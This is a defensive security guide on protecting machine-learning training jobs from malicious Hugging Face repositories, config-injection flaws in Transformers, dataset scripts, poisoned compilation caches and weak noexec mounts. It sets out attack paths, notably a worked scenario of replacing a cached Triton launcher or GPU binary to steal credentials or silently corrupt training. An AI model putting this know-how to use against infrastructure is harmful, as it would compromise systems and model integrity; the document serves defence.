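Malicious repositories are rare, but they can still reach many people. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* cites a 2026 case in which `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` became the top trending repository on the Hub and reached about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. It contained a program that stole passwords and SSH keys. Victims had to start the program themselves, so there were fewer infections than downloads.

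### Three failures of the consent setting

Many organizations forbid `trust_remote_code=True` and treat every other load as safe. Three vulnerabilities that became public in 2026 show why that isn't enough.

| Vulnerability | What went wrong with the setting off | Affected versions of Transformers | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | A field in `config.json` made the library import code from another repository | 4.56.0 to 5.2.x with the `kernels` package, according to its finders | 5.3.0 |
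| CVE-2026-5241 | `config.json` turned the setting back on | 5.2.0 | None listed in INCIBE's record |
| CVE-2026-80047 | The library saved a Python file before asking for permission | 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 | None as of 1 September 2026 |

The first one involves attention, the operation that lets a language model relate each piece of text to the others. Attention takes up much of a model's computing time, so developers write special GPU kernels for it. Since version 4.50.0, Transformers can download ready-made kernels from the Hub. If the attention setting has the form `owner/repository`, the library downloads the Python package at that address and imports it.

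The program is supposed to choose that setting, but Transformers copied every field in `config.json` into its configuration object, including an internal field named `_attn_implementation_internal`. Anyone who published a model could therefore use this field to name a second repository, and the victim's job would import code from there. Pluto Security points out that the library guarded the public version of the field when reading a configuration, but removed the internal one only when saving one.

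OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected, whereas Pluto Security traces the flaw to a change in 4.56.0. The wider range is fine for deciding what to upgrade, but the narrower one is more useful for deciding which past jobs to investigate because it comes with an explanation of the code. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions while the flaw was open, but only 1.7 million of the `kernels` package. The attack required both, so the smaller figure is a better guide to the exposure.

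Version 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026, ignores the internal field and requires `trust_remote_code=True` for kernels from outside `kernels-community`, Hugging Face's own organization on the Hub. The release notes mentioned a security vulnerability only in a list of kernel fixes, and the public vulnerability record followed 81 days later. Until then, administrators who relied on such records to schedule upgrades had no warning. Administrators can still search cached `config.json` files for the internal field to find models that may have used the flaw.

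The second vulnerability is in the code for LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. LightGlue's configuration can contain the configuration of another model. According to *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), a record from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, the library read a value for `trust_remote_code` from the downloaded configuration and used it to load the inner model. A job could therefore run the repository's Python code even if it had set `trust_remote_code` to `False`.

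A team that never works with images could still be exposed, because the general `AutoModel` class chooses the model architecture from `config.json`, and any repository can specify LightGlue there. A job that expects one architecture can use that architecture's own class instead. It can also reject a downloaded `config.json` that contains a `trust_remote_code` field, which a model's publisher has no good reason to set.

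The third vulnerability is milder. Some repositories include a file, `custom_generate/generate.py`, that changes how a model produces text. CERT Coordination Center's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) explains that the library copied this file into the module cache before prompting the user to say whether they trusted it. If the user refused, the file didn't run but stayed on disk. CERT warns that a later, trusted load could use it if jobs share the cache.

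Hugging Face's *Loading models* covers version 5.17.0, which is well past the affected range, but CERT names no fixed release. The range may end at the last version tested. An administrator can check a newer version by loading a harmless test repository, refusing permission, and looking for the file in the cache.

Each of these flaws was in a different part of the library, and searching the team's code for `trust_remote_code=True` would have found none of them. It's therefore safer to assume that loading any unfamiliar model could run code. The team can first load the model in an isolated job without credentials, like the one for converting old checkpoints.

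### Dataset loading scripts

Datasets had a similar feature with weaker protection. Hugging Face's `datasets` library let dataset authors include a Python script that downloaded their files and turned them into examples. Zhao and colleagues describe how `load_dataset` ran the script named after the dataset by default. A researcher downloading training text could therefore run a stranger's code without knowing the feature existed.

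Hugging Face phased the scripts out in stages:

| Version of `datasets` | What happens when a dataset has a script |
|---|---|
| Before 2.16 | The script runs |
| 2.16 to 2.19 | The script runs, with a warning |
| 2.20 to 3.x | The script runs only with permission through `trust_remote_code` |
| 4.0 and later | The library refuses to load the dataset |

Since version 4.0, released in July 2025, authors have had to publish their data in a standard format such as Parquet (a compact format for tables), CSV or JSON, which the library reads with its own code. Any cleaning that the script used to do has to happen before the upload or in the user's own program.

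Many older datasets still have scripts, and the easiest way to use one is to install `datasets` 3.x. Some old projects have lockfiles that pin a version before 2.16. pip will check the hash of that version before installing it, but the library will then run whatever script is on the dataset's `main` branch. Cluster operators can search lockfiles for `datasets` versions below 4.0. If a project needs an old dataset, one isolated job can run the script and save the result as Parquet for the training jobs.

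### Pinning every repository

Hugging Face's *Sharing custom models* strongly encourages users to specify a commit hash, so that an author can't add malicious lines later. A single job may need several:

| What the job downloads | Where to put the full commit hash | What it gets otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, settings and tokenizer | `revision`, in every `from_pretrained` call | The newest commit on `main` |
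| Model code in a second repository | `code_revision` | The newest commit on that repository's `main` |
| An attention kernel | After `@` in the kernel's name | Whatever its owner has published on a branch |
| A dataset | `revision`, in `load_dataset` | The newest commit on `main` |

The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, can have its own Python code. It is easy to forget because the program loads it with a separate call.

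Pinning also helps if an owner abandons a name. Zhao and colleagues mention attackers who register the old names of well-known organizations' models. A job pinned to a particular commit will fail with an error when it tries to load from the impostor's repository, while one that loads `main` will run the impostor's code.

A commit hash gives weaker protection here than with `git clone`. The Hub's software normally requests individual files from a commit and doesn't recompute the commit's hash, so it relies on the server to send the right ones. Similarly, if the module cache's folder for a commit already contains a file, Transformers imports it without comparing it with the original. A job that can write to a shared cache can therefore change the code that other jobs run, even if they all pinned the same commit. Each job should have its own module cache, which takes almost no extra disk space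 because the files are small.

Someone still has to review the code before the team pins it. This is especially hard for an attention kernel, because much of its repository is already compiled.

### Copying the model's code into the team's repository

A team can avoid the Hub's copy of the code by reviewing the `modeling_` and `configuration_` files, adding them to its own repository and registering their classes with Transformers. The job can then load the weights with `trust_remote_code` off, and any change to the code goes through the team's normal review.

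This takes some work for each model, and the team no longer gets the author's bug fixes automatically. It makes more sense for a model the team will train for months than for 30 models a researcher wants to compare in an afternoon. The job still reads the downloaded `config.json`, so flaws like the first two above remain a risk unless the team keeps its own copy of that file too.

### Mirrors and offline mode

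An internal mirror of the Hugging Face Hub lets the organization decide which repositories its jobs can load and gives it one place to scan them, as Ant Group did. Like a package mirror, it should hold only approved repositories, because a mirror that fetches anything on request would also have delivered the second repository in the attention kernel attack. PyTorch Hub downloads from GitHub, so a Hugging Face mirror doesn't cover it.

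Jobs can also load models without contacting the Hub. Setting the environment variable `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` makes Hugging Face's software use only files already in its cache. An earlier job with network access has to download everything first. If the team missed a second repository, they will find out when the offline job fails without it.

Offline mode doesn't check the cached files, and it still runs cached code. If a job specifies `main`, the software uses the commit that the cache last recorded under that name, so nodes with different caches can run different code. A model's own Python code can also ignore the offline-mode variable and connect to the internet. The cluster therefore has to block outbound traffic as well, and the job should load its models from a read-only directory filled by a separate identity.

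## GPU kernels compiled during a run and shared compilation caches

After loading the model, the example job starts its first training step. A compiler in the signed image then produces machine code that didn't exist when the team signed the image, and the job saves this code in a directory it shares with other jobs.

Image scanners can examine GPU kernels that were compiled in advance and included in the container image, but not kernels that a job compiles or takes from a cache after it starts. Red Hat (2026) describes GPU kernels as ordinary files stored in the image next to PyTorch, which is true only of the first kind.

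### Why jobs compile code after they start

The fastest machine code for a calculation depends on the GPU model, the sizes of the arrays and the type of number in them. The person who builds the image rarely knows all of this, so several tools wait until the program first needs a piece of code and compile it then:

- Triton is a language for writing GPU kernels in Python-like syntax. Its compiler translates a kernel when the program first calls it.
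- `torch.compile`, a PyTorch feature, records a model's operations as a graph. A compiler named Inductor turns the graph into Triton kernels and Python code that calls them.
- PyTorch can also build extensions written in C++ or CUDA (NVIDIA's system for programming GPUs) on first use, by running an ordinary compiler on the source files.
- JAX, a numerical computing framework from Google, compiles whole functions with a compiler named XLA.
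- NVIDIA's driver compiles a program's intermediate code if the program has no binary for the GPU in the machine.

Compilation can be slow. In the forum thread *How to save torch.compile so we don't need to re-compile*, a user reported waiting over 15 minutes each time for Llama 3 70B to compile. So all these tools have compilation caches, which store the compiler's output for later runs.

### From a Python function to a GPU binary

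Triton's introductory example, `add_kernel`, adds two lists of numbers. Red Hat's *Understanding Triton Cache* (2025) lists the files Triton saves as it compiles a kernel like this one for an NVIDIA GPU:

1. Triton translates the Python source into its own intermediate language (`add_kernel.ttir`), which describes operations on blocks of numbers.
2. It rewrites this for a GPU (`.ttgir`), dividing each block among the GPU's threads.
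3. It converts the result to the language of LLVM, a general compiler toolkit (`.llir`).
4. LLVM produces PTX, a readable assembly language for NVIDIA GPUs (`.ptx`).
5. An assembler turns the PTX into the GPU binary (`.cubin`).

Triton also generates a short C program, the launcher, to start the GPU binary. The launcher takes the arguments from Python and calls the driver to run the kernel. A C compiler turns the launcher into a shared library, which Python imports into the training process. Triton stores the GPU binary and the launcher in separate directories of the same cache.

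On a later run, Triton loads the `.cubin` file without rebuilding it from the text files beside it, so the PTX in a cache directory may differ from the program the GPU runs.

### What the caches store

| Cache | Location setting and default | What the key covers | What the cache stores | How an entry loads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triton | `TRITON_CACHE_DIR`; `~/.triton/cache` | Triton's version and compiler files, the kernel's source and argument types, the GPU, compiler options, some environment variables | Intermediate text, GPU binary, metadata, launcher library | The driver loads the binary; Python imports the launcher |
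| `torch.compile` | `TORCHINDUCTOR_CACHE_DIR`; `/tmp/torchinductor_<username>` | The graph, the inputs' shapes and types, compiler settings, PyTorch's source files, the GPU and Triton version | Pickled objects, generated Python code, Triton's files | PyTorch unpickles the object, then runs the Python code |
| C++ and CUDA extensions | `TORCH_EXTENSIONS_DIR`; `~/.cache/torch_extensions` | No stored hash of the source; the build tool compares file times and build commands | Shared library | Python imports the library |
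| JAX | `JAX_COMPILATION_CACHE_DIR`; off until set | The unoptimized program, library version, compiler flags, number and type of devices | A compressed executable and its compile time | JAX unpacks it and hands it to XLA's runtime |
| CUDA driver | `CUDA_CACHE_PATH`; `~/.nv/ComputeCache` | The intermediate code and driver version, at least | GPU binary | The driver loads it |

Some environment variables can bring in code. `TRITON_KERNEL_OVERRIDE=1` makes Triton take a kernel's intermediate code from a separate directory, and `TRITON_CACHE_MANAGER` names a Python class that Triton imports to manage its cache. NVIDIA's *core.ssm.triton_cache_manager* uses `TRITON_CACHE_MANAGER` to prevent errors when many training processes build a cache on filesystems such as Lustre. An admission policy should allow only known values for both variables, and the starter program in the image should remove any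 other values.

### Why a matching key doesn't verify the output

Triton computes its key roughly like this:

key = SHA-256(compiler, kernel source, GPU, options, environment)

The key names the directory where Triton looks for the kernel. It works well for avoiding outdated code, because editing the kernel or upgrading Triton changes the key. But the compiled output can't be part of the hash, because Triton needs the key before it has compiled anything.

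Unlike an image digest, which is a hash of the image's content, a cache key is a hash of the compilation request. A matching cache key therefore shows that somebody stored a file under that request, but not that the compiler produced the file.

A kernel can also have more than one correct compiled output. PyTorch's *[pt2.0/inductor] Fix race in cache dir across ranks on the same host* describes two processes that compiled the same kernel under the same hash and occasionally got different but valid results, one using 544 bytes of the GPU's shared memory and the other 2,560. A defender who recompiles a suspicious kernel and finds a difference therefore can't conclude that someone tampered with it.

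In the PyTorch 2.6.0 source, Inductor checks cache keys more carefully than the files stored under them. It hashes every Python module in the PyTorch package to make sure an entry came from the same version. It then opens the directory for that key and unpickles the files one at a time until it finds a suitable graph. Because it unpickles each file before checking it, an extra file in the directory can run code even if it contains no usable graph. `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` doesn't cover these direct pickle loads.

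Each file's name is a SHA-256 hash of its contents, but the loader doesn't recompute the hash. Recomputing it would catch a damaged file but not one written by an attacker, who can name the file with the matching hash. Administrators may want to check whether their release still loads files this way.

### A replaced entry in a shared cache

The following example is inferred from the design of these caches, not taken from a reported attack. Suppose the team sets `TRITON_CACHE_DIR` to `/shared/lm/cache` for all its jobs, and every job can write there.

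1. On Monday, the training job compiles its kernels and saves them in the cache.
2. That night, a malicious package takes over the data-cleaning job and replaces the launcher library for one kernel.
3. On Tuesday, the training job restarts from the signed image with the same pinned commit and the same package hashes.
4. Triton computes the same key as on Monday, finds the replaced launcher and imports it into the training process.

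Every check on the source code passes because the source hasn't changed. Rebuilding and re-signing the image wouldn't help, since a clean image with the same Triton version and kernel produces the same cache key and loads the same cached file. A kernel that the team edits daily would get a new key within a day, but one in a pinned library could keep its key for months.

The consequences depend on which part of the entry the attacker replaces:

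| Replaced part | Where it runs | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher, extension library, pickled object or generated Python | On the CPU, in the training process | Read storage keys and files, open network connections, change checkpoints |
| GPU binary | On the GPU | Read and change the process's GPU memory, including weights and gradients |

A GPU binary can't open a file or a network connection by itself, so it needs host code to steal credentials, but it can change the model without any. For example, it could apply a slightly wrong normalization in every training step, and the job would finish with a worse model and no error message. Comparing the binary's results with a simple reference version's would catch this, but only on the inputs tested.

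### What the projects say about trust

JAX warns that sharing a cache is equivalent to letting anyone who can write to it run code on the user's machine. vLLM's *Security* states that vLLM loads cache contents, including formats that can run arbitrary code, without cryptographic checks, and tells users to protect the cache as carefully as the installation.

Red Hat's *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* (2026) confirms that Triton loads a matching cached kernel without further checks, but is more cautious about the consequences. It calls the potential for outright exploitation unclear and emphasizes crashes and corruption instead. This seems to understate the risk of a cache that includes the launcher, because importing the launcher runs its code.

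Even the basic behaviour of the driver's cache is hard to establish. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Persisting CUDA cache between boots*, a developer asked whether the driver rejects a corrupted entry or loads it. The respondent gave no details of how the driver reads the cache and suggested turning the cache off with `CUDA_CACHE_DISABLE`.

Published advisories cover similar mistakes in other software. Apache TVM's *Security Guide* reports that part of its machine learning compiler looked up cached functions by hash without confirming that the functions were equal, so it could confuse two different functions with the same hash. Corgea's *llama-index-core insecurely handles temporary files* describes a library that kept its cache in `/tmp/llama_index`, where other users of the machine could tamper with it. Inductor's default cache directory is also in `/tmp` and has a predictable name. A container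 normally has its own `/tmp`, but jobs that mount the machine's `/tmp` could reach each other's files.

According to PyTorch's *SECURITY.md*, the shared cache that speeds up the project's automated builds also makes them vulnerable to corrupted entries. PyTorch's developers therefore advise against running the resulting binaries anywhere with access to sensitive information.

### Caches on a server

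PyTorch can store compilation cache entries over the network on a Redis server, an in-memory database. Release 2.6.0 unpickles whatever the server returns for a key, and unpickling can execute code. Anyone who can write to that server can therefore run code in the jobs that use it, even without a shared filesystem.

To clean up, the team has to clear the machines' local caches as well as the server. When Inductor finds a remote entry, it saves a copy in the machine's local cache and uses that copy in later runs, according to PyTorch.

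Amazon's compilation cache for its Trainium AI chips keeps the first result it receives for each program. In AWS's example, two nodes compile the same program, and the second doesn't save its result because the first has already stored one. Later nodes download the stored result instead of compiling. Keeping the first result prevents accidental overwrites, but if an attacker could store a false result first, an honest node wouldn't replace it.

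A service can also spread cache entries without anyone deciding to share them. At Replicate, a company that runs models for customers, containers load compiled code from a cache when they start and update the cache when they shut down. Replicate separates the caches by model version, which limits how far a bad entry could spread.

### Private caches and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to give each job an empty cache directory that no other job can write to. The job specification has to set the location of every cache the program uses, because Triton's setting doesn't affect JAX or the CUDA driver. Setting `TORCHINDUCTOR_FORCE_DISABLE_CACHES=1` turns off Inductor's caching, but the job then recompiles after each restart.

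Each new job pays for compilation once:

GPU-hours lost = compile time in hours × number of waiting GPUs

| Published measurement | Time that a cache could save | Cost on 512 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B in vLLM, on a machine with two AMD GPUs | 50 seconds | 7 GPU-hours |
| Llama 3 70B with `torch.compile` | Up to about 15 minutes | 128 GPU-hours |

The first row comes from Red Hat's *Skip the JITters* (2026), where startup took 112 seconds without a cache and 62 with one. Both measurements are for running a model rather than training it, so they are only a rough guide. A 15-minute wait on 512 GPUs uses 128 GPU-hours, about 0.03% of the 368,640 in a 30-day run. For such a run, a private cache is clearly worth the delay. The delay is much more annoying for a researcher who keeps restarting a ten-minute test and waits 15 minutes each time.

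If a node fails, its replacement may have to compile all its kernels while the other nodes wait. Keeping the cache on shared storage for the length of the run avoids this delay, and other runs can't tamper with the cache if only that run has write access. A compromised run could still leave bad entries for its own restarts, as it can with checkpoints.

### Caches that only a build job can write

Teams that start many similar jobs can share a cache safely if one trusted job fills it and the others can only read it. The trusted job should run only reviewed code, because any code it runs could write to the cache.

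According to JAX's *Persistent compilation cache*, every process compiles on the first run, but only the rank 0 process saves the results. In a job with 512 processes, the other 511 never need write access. All of them usually run under the same identity, though, so the storage server can't restrict write access to rank 0. JAX recommends shared storage for jobs on several nodes. It also allows one node to compile for the rest by simulating a larger cluster, provided that node has the same GPU model as the real ones, so a separate build job can fill the cache before training starts.

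PyTorch can pack its compilation cache entries into one bundle, which another job can load with `torch.compiler.load_cache_artifacts`. The team can put the bundle's SHA-256 hash in the job specification, and the program should check that the bundle matches that hash before calling the function.

Any shared cache will lack some kernels that a job needs, for example after somebody changes an array's size. The job should compile these into a private directory instead of the shared cache.

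### Signed entries

Red Hat has built an experimental extension that checks a signature before Triton uses a cached kernel. An operator generates the kernels, tests them, copies them to a new directory and signs each file. In the demonstration, Red Hat overwrote part of one file with random bytes, and Triton stopped with an "Invalid signature" error.

This ties an entry to the person who approved it, but the extension leaves several openings:

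- PyTorch and vLLM have their own loaders and caches. The extension can check a kernel when Triton first supplies it, but not when these programs later load it from their own cache.
- The demonstration leaves out the directories with driver stubs, the host-side libraries that load and start kernels. An attacker would gain most from replacing those.
- The extension checks the files and then passes their names to the driver software, which opens them again. The signed directory should therefore be read-only, so that nobody can swap a file in between.

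Signatures should cover the cache key together with the files. Otherwise, someone could store a correctly signed old kernel under a new kernel's key.

### Compiling before the team signs the image

A team can also run a few training steps in a build job and copy the filled caches into the image, so the image's signature covers the kernels and launchers too. The caches should stay at the same path, because Triton's entries contain full file paths. The training job compiles any kernel missing from the image during the run and writes it to the container's own filesystem, which is deleted when the job ends.

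Red Hat's Model Cache Vault packages the cache as a separate image, which a team can sign with Cosign and replace without rebuilding the main image. A related project, GKM, uses Kyverno to verify these signatures on Kubernetes. Red Hat prefers this approach to compiling everything ahead of time and forbidding later compilation, because a job assigned to an unexpected GPU can still compile what it needs. For a run with valuable weights, a team may prefer to let such a job fail, since it knows which GPUs the run will use and nobody has checked the kernels compiled later.

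Precompiled kernels still need a trusted source, so the job that builds the image should check package hashes like any other job. vLLM's instructions for building its image installed a package of precompiled kernels, `flashinfer-jit-cache`, from a separate index, but nobody had registered that name on PyPI. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-54232 Detail* (2026), an attacker who registered it could have run code as root during the build and put a backdoor in every resulting image. vLLM fixed this in version 0.22.1.

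## Read-only and noexec mounts

On Linux, a read-only mount stops the job from changing the files on it, and a noexec mount stops the kernel from executing its files or mapping them into memory as machine code. Python can still run scripts from a mount with both options set.

### What the kernel enforces

When a process tries to create, change, rename or delete a file, the kernel checks two read-only flags. According to the Linux manual page *mount(2)*, one applies to every mount of the filesystem on that machine, and the other applies to a single mount. The write succeeds only if neither flag is set.

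A read-only setting can apply to a whole filesystem or to a single mount of it. Containers normally get a read-only mount, which stops only that container from writing. If a training container has a read-only view of a directory that a git-sync sidecar updates, the sidecar can still replace the code later. With network storage, even making the whole filesystem read-only on one machine doesn't stop other machines from writing to it.

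The kernel applies noexec at two points:

1. When a process asks the kernel to start a program from the mount, the kernel returns a permission error, as the Linux Programmer's Manual's *EXECVE(2)* documents.
2. When a process asks to map a file from the mount into memory as executable code, the kernel also refuses, according to Linux manual pages' *mmap(2)*.

The second check affects Python's compiled extension modules, which are shared libraries. To import one, Python calls the dynamic linker, which tries to map the library's code into memory. The kernel blocks the mapping, and the import fails.

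Early kernels had only the first check. Debian's *Mounting partitions the right way* notes that users could easily get around noexec then. One way was to run the dynamic linker, which was on an ordinary mount, with the forbidden program as an argument. The kernel applied its check only to the linker. FUNET's *patch-2.4.25 linux-2.4.25/mm/mmap.c* contains the fix for that generation of kernels, a few lines that reject executable mappings from noexec mounts.

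Noexec also doesn't block scripts that are passed to an interpreter. It blocks `./startup.sh` because the kernel has to start the script itself. But if the job runs `bash startup.sh`, the kernel starts Bash from the signed image, and Bash then opens the script as an ordinary text file. The kernel patch series *Script execution control (was O_MAYEXEC)* acknowledges that noexec covers compiled programs but that Python and Perl scripts need further kernel support.

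The table shows what the two options do for each kind of file:

| File | Writable mount | Read-only mount | Read-only and noexec mount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell script, run as `./startup.sh` | Runs; the job can change it | Runs; the job can't change it | Blocked |
| Shell script, run as `bash startup.sh` | Runs; the job can change it | Runs; the job can't change it | Runs; the job can't change it |
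| Python source | Runs; the job can change it | Runs; the job can't change it | Runs; the job can't change it |
| Python bytecode | Runs; the job can change it | Runs; the job can't change it | Runs; the job can't change it |
| Shared library | Loads; the job can change it | Loads; the job can't change it | Blocked |
| Pickle | Loads and can call functions; the job can change it | Loads and can call functions; the job can't change it | Loads and can call functions; the job can't change it |
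| GPU binary | Loads; the job can change it | Loads; the job can't change it | Loads; the job can't change it |

Pickles and GPU binaries load from a noexec mount because programs read them as data. The unpickler carries out a pickle's instructions itself, and the GPU driver copies a kernel's machine code to the GPU, where the CPU's memory protections don't apply. But Triton's launcher is a shared library, which noexec blocks from loading, so a Triton cache on a noexec mount is unusable even though its GPU binaries would load.

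A noexec mount would have blocked only some of the attacks described earlier. The malicious code in LiteLLM's March 2026 releases was in a Python source file and a startup hook, which would have run normally from a noexec mount. The fake `torchtriton` contained a compiled program, which noexec would have blocked. But the real Triton also contains compiled code, so it wouldn't have worked from a noexec mount either.

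Noexec also doesn't contain an attacker whose Python code is already running. It applies only to files on the mount, and a process can normally put machine code in memory that isn't backed by a file and run it. Just-in-time compilers depend on this.

### Read-only settings on Kubernetes

In a pod specification, `readOnly: true` on a volume mount makes the volume read-only for that container, but other containers in the pod can mount the same volume as writable. Kubernetes uses a volume's access mode, such as `ReadOnlyMany`, mainly to match volumes with requests and doesn't enforce it as write protection.

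Setting `readOnlyRootFilesystem: true` makes the filesystem that comes from the image read-only. This stops pip and any malicious package from altering the image's `site-packages`, but it doesn't apply to volumes, which have their own settings.

Making a mount read-only doesn't make the mounts nested inside it read-only. Suppose a node has `/shared` on one filesystem and another filesystem attached at `/shared/lm/lib`. A recursive bind mount brings both into the container, which could then write to the shared modules through a volume marked read-only. The Kubernetes setting `recursiveReadOnly: Enabled` makes every nested mount read-only, and the pod won't start if the node can't do this. With `IfPossible`, the pod starts without an error in that case, and only the outer mount is sure to be read-only.

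Noexec takes more work because the pod specification has traditionally had no field for it. Administrators can usually add it to a persistent volume's mount options, but the container runtime may drop it when mounting the volume into the container. According to the Linux manual pages, changing a mount's flags replaces the whole set, so a runtime that adds the read-only flag without repeating noexec would make the mount executable again. The file `/proc/self/mountinfo` in a running container lists the flags in force.

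Noexec also applies to a mount rather than to the files themselves. If the job has `/shared/lm` mounted with noexec and `/shared` mounted without it, a library that fails to load through the first path may load through the second.

A container with the Linux privilege `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` may be able to remove either flag by remounting, so the admission policy has to reject privileged containers. The flags should also be set from the start, because Linux refuses to make a filesystem read-only while a program has one of its files open for writing, as is likely during an incident.

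### Writable places that remain

Even with a read-only root filesystem, a training job needs somewhere to write:

- **`/tmp`.** Teams usually attach an `emptyDir` there, a temporary volume that Kubernetes creates for the pod. It normally allows execution. It also survives when Kubernetes restarts a crashed container in the same pod, so a malicious file can be there for the second attempt.
- **`/dev/shm`.** This shared-memory directory lets processes on one machine exchange data. Common container runtimes provide 64 MB with noexec. PyTorch's data loaders often need more, so teams replace it with a larger in-memory volume, and the replacement usually lacks noexec.
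- **In-memory files.** A Linux program can create a file that has no path in any mounted directory, and can normally execute it. No mount option in the job specification covers such files. Since Linux 6.3, administrators have had a setting, `vm.memfd_noexec`, that can refuse to create executable ones.
- **Results and caches.** The job has to save its checkpoints and any kernels it compiles, and later processes load both.

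None of these directories should be on Python's import path. Mount options can't keep them off it, but the isolation switches and the starter program described earlier help do so.

### What breaks in ordinary training

Turning on both options everywhere stops many training jobs within the first minute.

| What fails | Why | Usual exception |
|---|---|---|
| `pip install` in the start script | pip can't write to the image's `site-packages` | Put the packages in the image |
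| Python's temporary files | No writable `/tmp` | A private volume at `/tmp` |
| Model downloads and settings saved in the home directory | The home directory is read-only | An empty private home directory for each job |
| A conda environment on shared storage | Noexec blocks its Python interpreter and compiled packages | Put the environment in the image |
| Triton and `torch.compile` | Noexec blocks libraries they have just compiled | Caches filled in advance and stored in the image, or a private executable cache |
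| Packages that pip builds from source | The build may compile small programs in `/tmp` and run them | Build the wheel in a separate job |
| Compiled packages that Ray installs for a job | Ray keeps them under `/tmp` by default | Put the packages in the image |

When noexec blocks a library, the error is usually "failed to map segment from shared object", which doesn't mention noexec. A researcher who searches for the message will probably find advice to use a different temporary directory. If the new directory is shared and allows execution, the job works again, but other jobs can tamper with its libraries.

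A private executable cache is a reasonable exception because only code already running in the job can write to it, and no other job loads from it. Some failures are also harmless. For example, if Python can't save bytecode beside a module, it still runs the module and compiles it again next time.

### AT_EXECVE_CHECK

Linux 6.14, released in 2025, added a way for an interpreter to find out whether the kernel would allow a script to run. Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* describes a procedure like this:

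1. Python opens `main.py` and gets a file descriptor, the kernel's handle for an open file.
2. Python calls `execveat`, a function for starting programs, with that descriptor and the flag `AT_EXECVE_CHECK`.
3. The kernel applies the rules it would use if the job had run `./main.py` directly, including execute permission, noexec and any security modules. It returns the result without starting anything.
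4. Python reads two settings on its own process, called securebits, to find out whether it should enforce the result.
5. If it may continue, Python reads the script through the same descriptor, so nobody can swap in another file at that path after the check.

The first securebit, `SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE`, tells the interpreter to reject files that fail the check. The second, `SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE`, tells it to reject commands that don't come from a file, such as the program text after `python -c`. (Commands piped from a file can still run if the file passes.) A container runtime can set both before the job starts and lock them, so that the job can't turn them off. For an interpreter that supports the check, the combinations work like this:

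| Restrict files | Deny interactive | A script on a noexec mount | `python -c` with a short program | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Runs | Runs | Logging what would fail before enforcing anything |
| On | Off | Rejected | Runs | Sessions for trusted users |
| Off | On | Runs | Rejected | Services whose scripts another system verifies |
| On | On | Rejected | Rejected | Services that run only trusted scripts |

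With both on, the `python -c` job from Ray's permissions guide would fail, and so would an import from `/shared/lm/lib` if that directory were on a noexec mount. If the directory allowed execution, an attacker who owned a file there could give it execute permission, and it would pass the check. The check is useful only if untrusted users can't create executable files, so every writable mount needs noexec or an equivalent rule.

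Before turning on enforcement in a training image, the team would have to add execute permission to thousands of trusted files. The kernel's documentation recommends checking every file that contains code, which for Python includes imported modules. pip normally installs those without execute permission, because Python has never needed it.

Checkpoints are harder still. Python's ordinary file-opening function can't detect that a program is about to unpickle the contents, so PyTorch's loader would have to make the check itself. The job also writes its own checkpoints, which conflicts with the rule that a job can't create files it is allowed to execute.

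Someone with write access can also edit the script in place after the check and before the interpreter reads it. *Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)* (Salaün, August 2025) proposed a flag that would block such writes. On network storage, the flag might not stop a writer on another machine, so published code should never change in place.

### Support in 2026

Interpreter support lags well behind the kernel feature. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference list four earlier proposals for the feature, and name Python, Perl, Bash and the C library as software that still needed changes. Version 23 of *Script execution control (was O_MAYEXEC)* (2024) links to a Python proof of concept written for an earlier version of the interface. In August 2025, a talk description for Linux Security Summit Europe (2025) still listed adapting the interpreters as a next step.

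Some of the groundwork was still in progress the following summer, when Soss (2026) submitted a patch on 30 June, *add execveat syscall wrapper*, to give musl an ordinary function for calling `execveat`. musl is a small C library popular in container images. The more common library, glibc, has had such a function since 2021.

There is no clear evidence that a standard release of Python, Perl or Bash performs the check, so administrators should assume that theirs doesn't. They can test an interpreter by setting the first securebit and using the interpreter to run a harmless script from a noexec mount. If the script runs, the interpreter either doesn't support the check or ignores the result.

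An organization could build its own Python with the check, and might combine it with Python's audit hooks. It would then have to maintain that version and adapt or remove every other interpreter in the image, because a shell without the check would still run any script the attacker gave it. The cluster would also need Linux 6.14 or a distribution that has added the feature to an older kernel, as openEuler's developers have worked to do.

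### Integrity Policy Enforcement

Noexec applies to every file on a mount. Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE), a Linux security module, can instead let only files with a verified origin execute. A policy might deny everything by default and allow code only from a filesystem whose contents the kernel checks against a signed hash. A compiled library that someone copied to the shared drive would then fail to load, whatever its permissions.

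For compiled code, the kernel applies the policy whenever a process starts a program, maps a file as executable or makes existing memory executable. Scripts have the same gap as before. Huang (2025) connected IPE to the new check in *ipe: Add AT_EXECVE_CHECK support for script enforcement*, but pointed out that existing interpreters won't benefit until somebody adds the call to them. With an unmodified Python, IPE can guarantee that the interpreter is genuine but not that the script is.

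Code generated in memory is also a problem because IPE has no way to ensure its integrity, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)*. IPE's memory check runs even when no file backs the memory, so a policy that denies by default would probably block such code altogether. Some numerical libraries generate CPU code in memory, and Triton needs to load launchers it has just compiled. A team would have to test its whole software stack and ship verified caches.

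The policy also applies to the whole machine rather than one container, so it has to allow the host's own programs, the GPU driver's libraries and every image that runs there. This is realistic for machines reserved for long runs with valuable weights, because their software rarely changes. On a shared research cluster, a user who installed a compiled package would need an exception.

### Outsiders, storage writers and neighbouring jobs

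If an outsider gets a malicious package into the job, a read-only root filesystem only keeps the package from altering the image's files. A noexec mount keeps the package from running a compiled tool saved there, but a credential stealer written in Python doesn't need one.

Mounting storage read-only in the training job doesn't stop someone who can write to that storage from elsewhere, because the job still reads their edits. Noexec or IPE would reject a replaced shared library, but the same person could edit a Python file instead. Until interpreters support the check, the defence has to come from storage permissions and from verifying the code before it runs.

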